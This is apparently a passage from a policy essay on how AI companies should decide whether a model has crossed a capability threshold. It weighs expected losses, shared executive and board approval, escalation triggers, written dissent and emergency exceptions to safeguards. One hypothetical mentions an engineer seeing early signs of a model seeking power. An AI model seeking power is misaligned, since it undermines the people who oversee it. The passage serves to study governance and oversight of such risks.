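In the earlier example of an eleven-week review, keeping the safeguards on gave a much smaller expected loss than leaving them off for a model with a 15% chance of being over the threshold. For a model with only a 1% chance, leaving them off gives the smaller expected loss. With the same weekly losses, 0.05 for needless safeguards and 1 for a missed crossing, two weeks of safeguards lose about 0.1 and prevent only 0.02 in expected harm. The two are equal at a 4.8% chance, the same as the cut-off for someone who counts all of the harm. A company therefore shouldn't hold every minor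 update until the directors have read about it. It needs a way to pick out the doubtful models without relying only on the executives' own confidence.

The rule also has to cover cancelling a declaration that a model has crossed the threshold. If the chief executive could do this alone, they could cancel a declaration whenever it became inconvenient. Cancelling one should require the same two approvals as clearing the model.

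The cost of keeping safeguards on depends on whether the company has finished them. A company that already runs all its recent models under ASL-3 can do the same for the next one at little cost. But if a model may have reached a threshold for which the safeguards aren't finished, the company may have to postpone its release and restrict staff use. A two-week delay could then be expensive, which would give the executives a strong reason to finish the safeguards earlier.

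### Objections to sharing the decision

If two bodies must clear a model, each can blame the other for a mistake. Schuett quotes a common complaint about the three lines of defence: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He also advises against splitting responsibility for AI risk between executives, which is a reason against Anthropic's practice of having two executives decide together.

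Executives and directors could sign for different things. Executives could certify that staff ran the required tests and that the report includes the important results, and state the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. The directors could then certify that they find that probability acceptable. The executives would be at fault if the report had left out a worrying test, while the directors would be at fault if the report had put the chance of a crossing at 15% and they had accepted it.

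Executives may take less care if they expect the board to catch their mistakes. In the example with independent errors, the executives' miss rate would have to rise from 30% to 75% before the two bodies together did no better than careful executives alone. An increase that large seems unlikely.

If the board reads only the executives' report, the margin is smaller and depends on what the executives neglect. If they read the evidence less carefully but test as much as before, the board can still catch most of the extra errors, and the executives' miss rate could rise to about 50% before the benefit disappeared. But if they cut back on testing, evidence of some crossings would never reach the report, and only four more such cases in every 100 crossings would cancel the benefit. A company that shares the decision should therefore protect its testing budget first.

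Executives and the board may deadlock if executives want to clear a model and the board refuses. The safeguards stay on while they argue, so the public isn't exposed, but the company could lose money for months. Directors who refuse should have to say what test result would change their minds, and the company could then run that test. If they still refuse after seeing the result, an evaluator whom both sides accepted in advance could give an opinion. A director who can't name any result that would be reassuring is objecting to the threshold or to the release, and should raise that separately.

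**False alarms.** Compared with leaving the decision to executives, letting either body declare a crossing prevents 2.7 missed crossings per 100 models in the table but adds about eight false alarms. If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this is well worth it. It would not be if a missed crossing were less than about three times as bad, or if fewer than about 2.6% of the models had crossed.

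Executives could sincerely consider the rule wasteful even if it would benefit everyone else. If they count only a tenth of the harm from missed crossings, they would value preventing 2.7 of them at 5.4 and put their loss from the extra false alarms at 8.1. A company would also lose customers to competitors with looser rules, which is a fair reason to want the same rule across the industry. Still, the company can reverse a false alarm once it has better evidence, so much of the loss is delay.

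### What should send a case to the board

A test result above its warning mark, a dissent from an internal reviewer, or a high enough estimated probability should send a case to the board. Gomez and colleagues list similar reasons for extra audits, including safety incidents and unexpected gains in ability. For threshold rulings, it would be sensible to add three more:

- Staff skipped or shortened a required test.
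- An outside evaluator disagrees with the company's conclusion.
- The company has changed the wording of the threshold, or how it interprets it, since the last comparable ruling.

The third would have applied when Anthropic redefined progress in its threshold for automated research. A company could still improve a bad definition, but the directors would know that the new definition might have changed whether the model crossed the threshold.

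Executives shouldn't be the only people who can escalate a case. The head of testing and the head of audit could each have the right to do so without permission. Some companies use a committee of senior staff instead. At G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, a Frontier AI Governance Board oversees escalation decisions. Its members are three risk and responsible-AI managers and the general counsel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored G42 at 50% for having people who can advise and challenge management. Such a committee can bring useful expertise, but managers may hesitate to escalate a colleague's ruling.

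### Deadlines and written dissent

The order in which people see the evidence affects how independent their errors are. Directors who read the executives' conclusion first will tend to look for reasons to agree with it. A company could use a timetable like this for doubtful cases:

1. Staff send the report, including the underlying test results, to the executives and the board committee on the same day. The safeguards are already on.
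2. Each committee member writes down an estimate of the probability of a crossing before seeing the executives' ruling.
3. Executives rule within a week and give their own estimate.
4. If they want to clear the model, the committee agrees, refuses with reasons, or orders another test within a further two weeks.

In the earlier example, the three weeks would mean a loss of 0.15 if the model is safe. If the committee misses its deadline, the safeguards should stay on, since otherwise directors who were too busy to decide would clear the model by default. The committee would need some other reason to decide on time, such as having to explain each late decision to the trust or in the company's next published report.

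Anyone who tested the model or reviewed the report should be able to attach a short written dissent, and nobody should be able to remove or summarise it. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers' objections never got past managers two levels below the final decision. Sending dissents directly to everyone who must approve a clearance avoids that problem. The writer should state which result they distrust and what test would settle the matter, so that executives have something specific to answer. Directors might stop reading dissents if they became routine, but a page or two on a few close cases each year isn't much to read.

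### Direct access to directors

Some staff will have doubts they don't want to put in writing, so committee members could talk to the testers without managers present before agreeing to clear a doubtful model. The committee members should choose whom to meet, because an executive would naturally send the people who explain the company's position best.

Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for employees who fear retaliation. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Auditors could take the concern to the board without revealing secrets outside the company. He acknowledges that internal audit doesn't typically do this, and that senior management often finds informal ways to influence auditors. The board should therefore hire the head of audit, set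 their pay, and have the sole power to dismiss them.

### An emergency rule

In an emergency, any one of several named people should be able to switch on the safeguards immediately. They could include the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the head of security and the chair of the board committee. Whoever did so would notify the others within a day, and the safeguards would stay on until the executives and the committee agreed to clear the model.

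Emergencies can also create pressure to switch safeguards off. During a large cyberattack, for example, a hospital or a government might ask for help that the safeguards block. One executive and one director could jointly approve an exception, limited to named users and expiring after 72 hours. If no director could be reached, the safeguards would stay on. The exception wouldn't count as a clearance, so the model would return to its earlier safeguards when it expired, without a new ruling.
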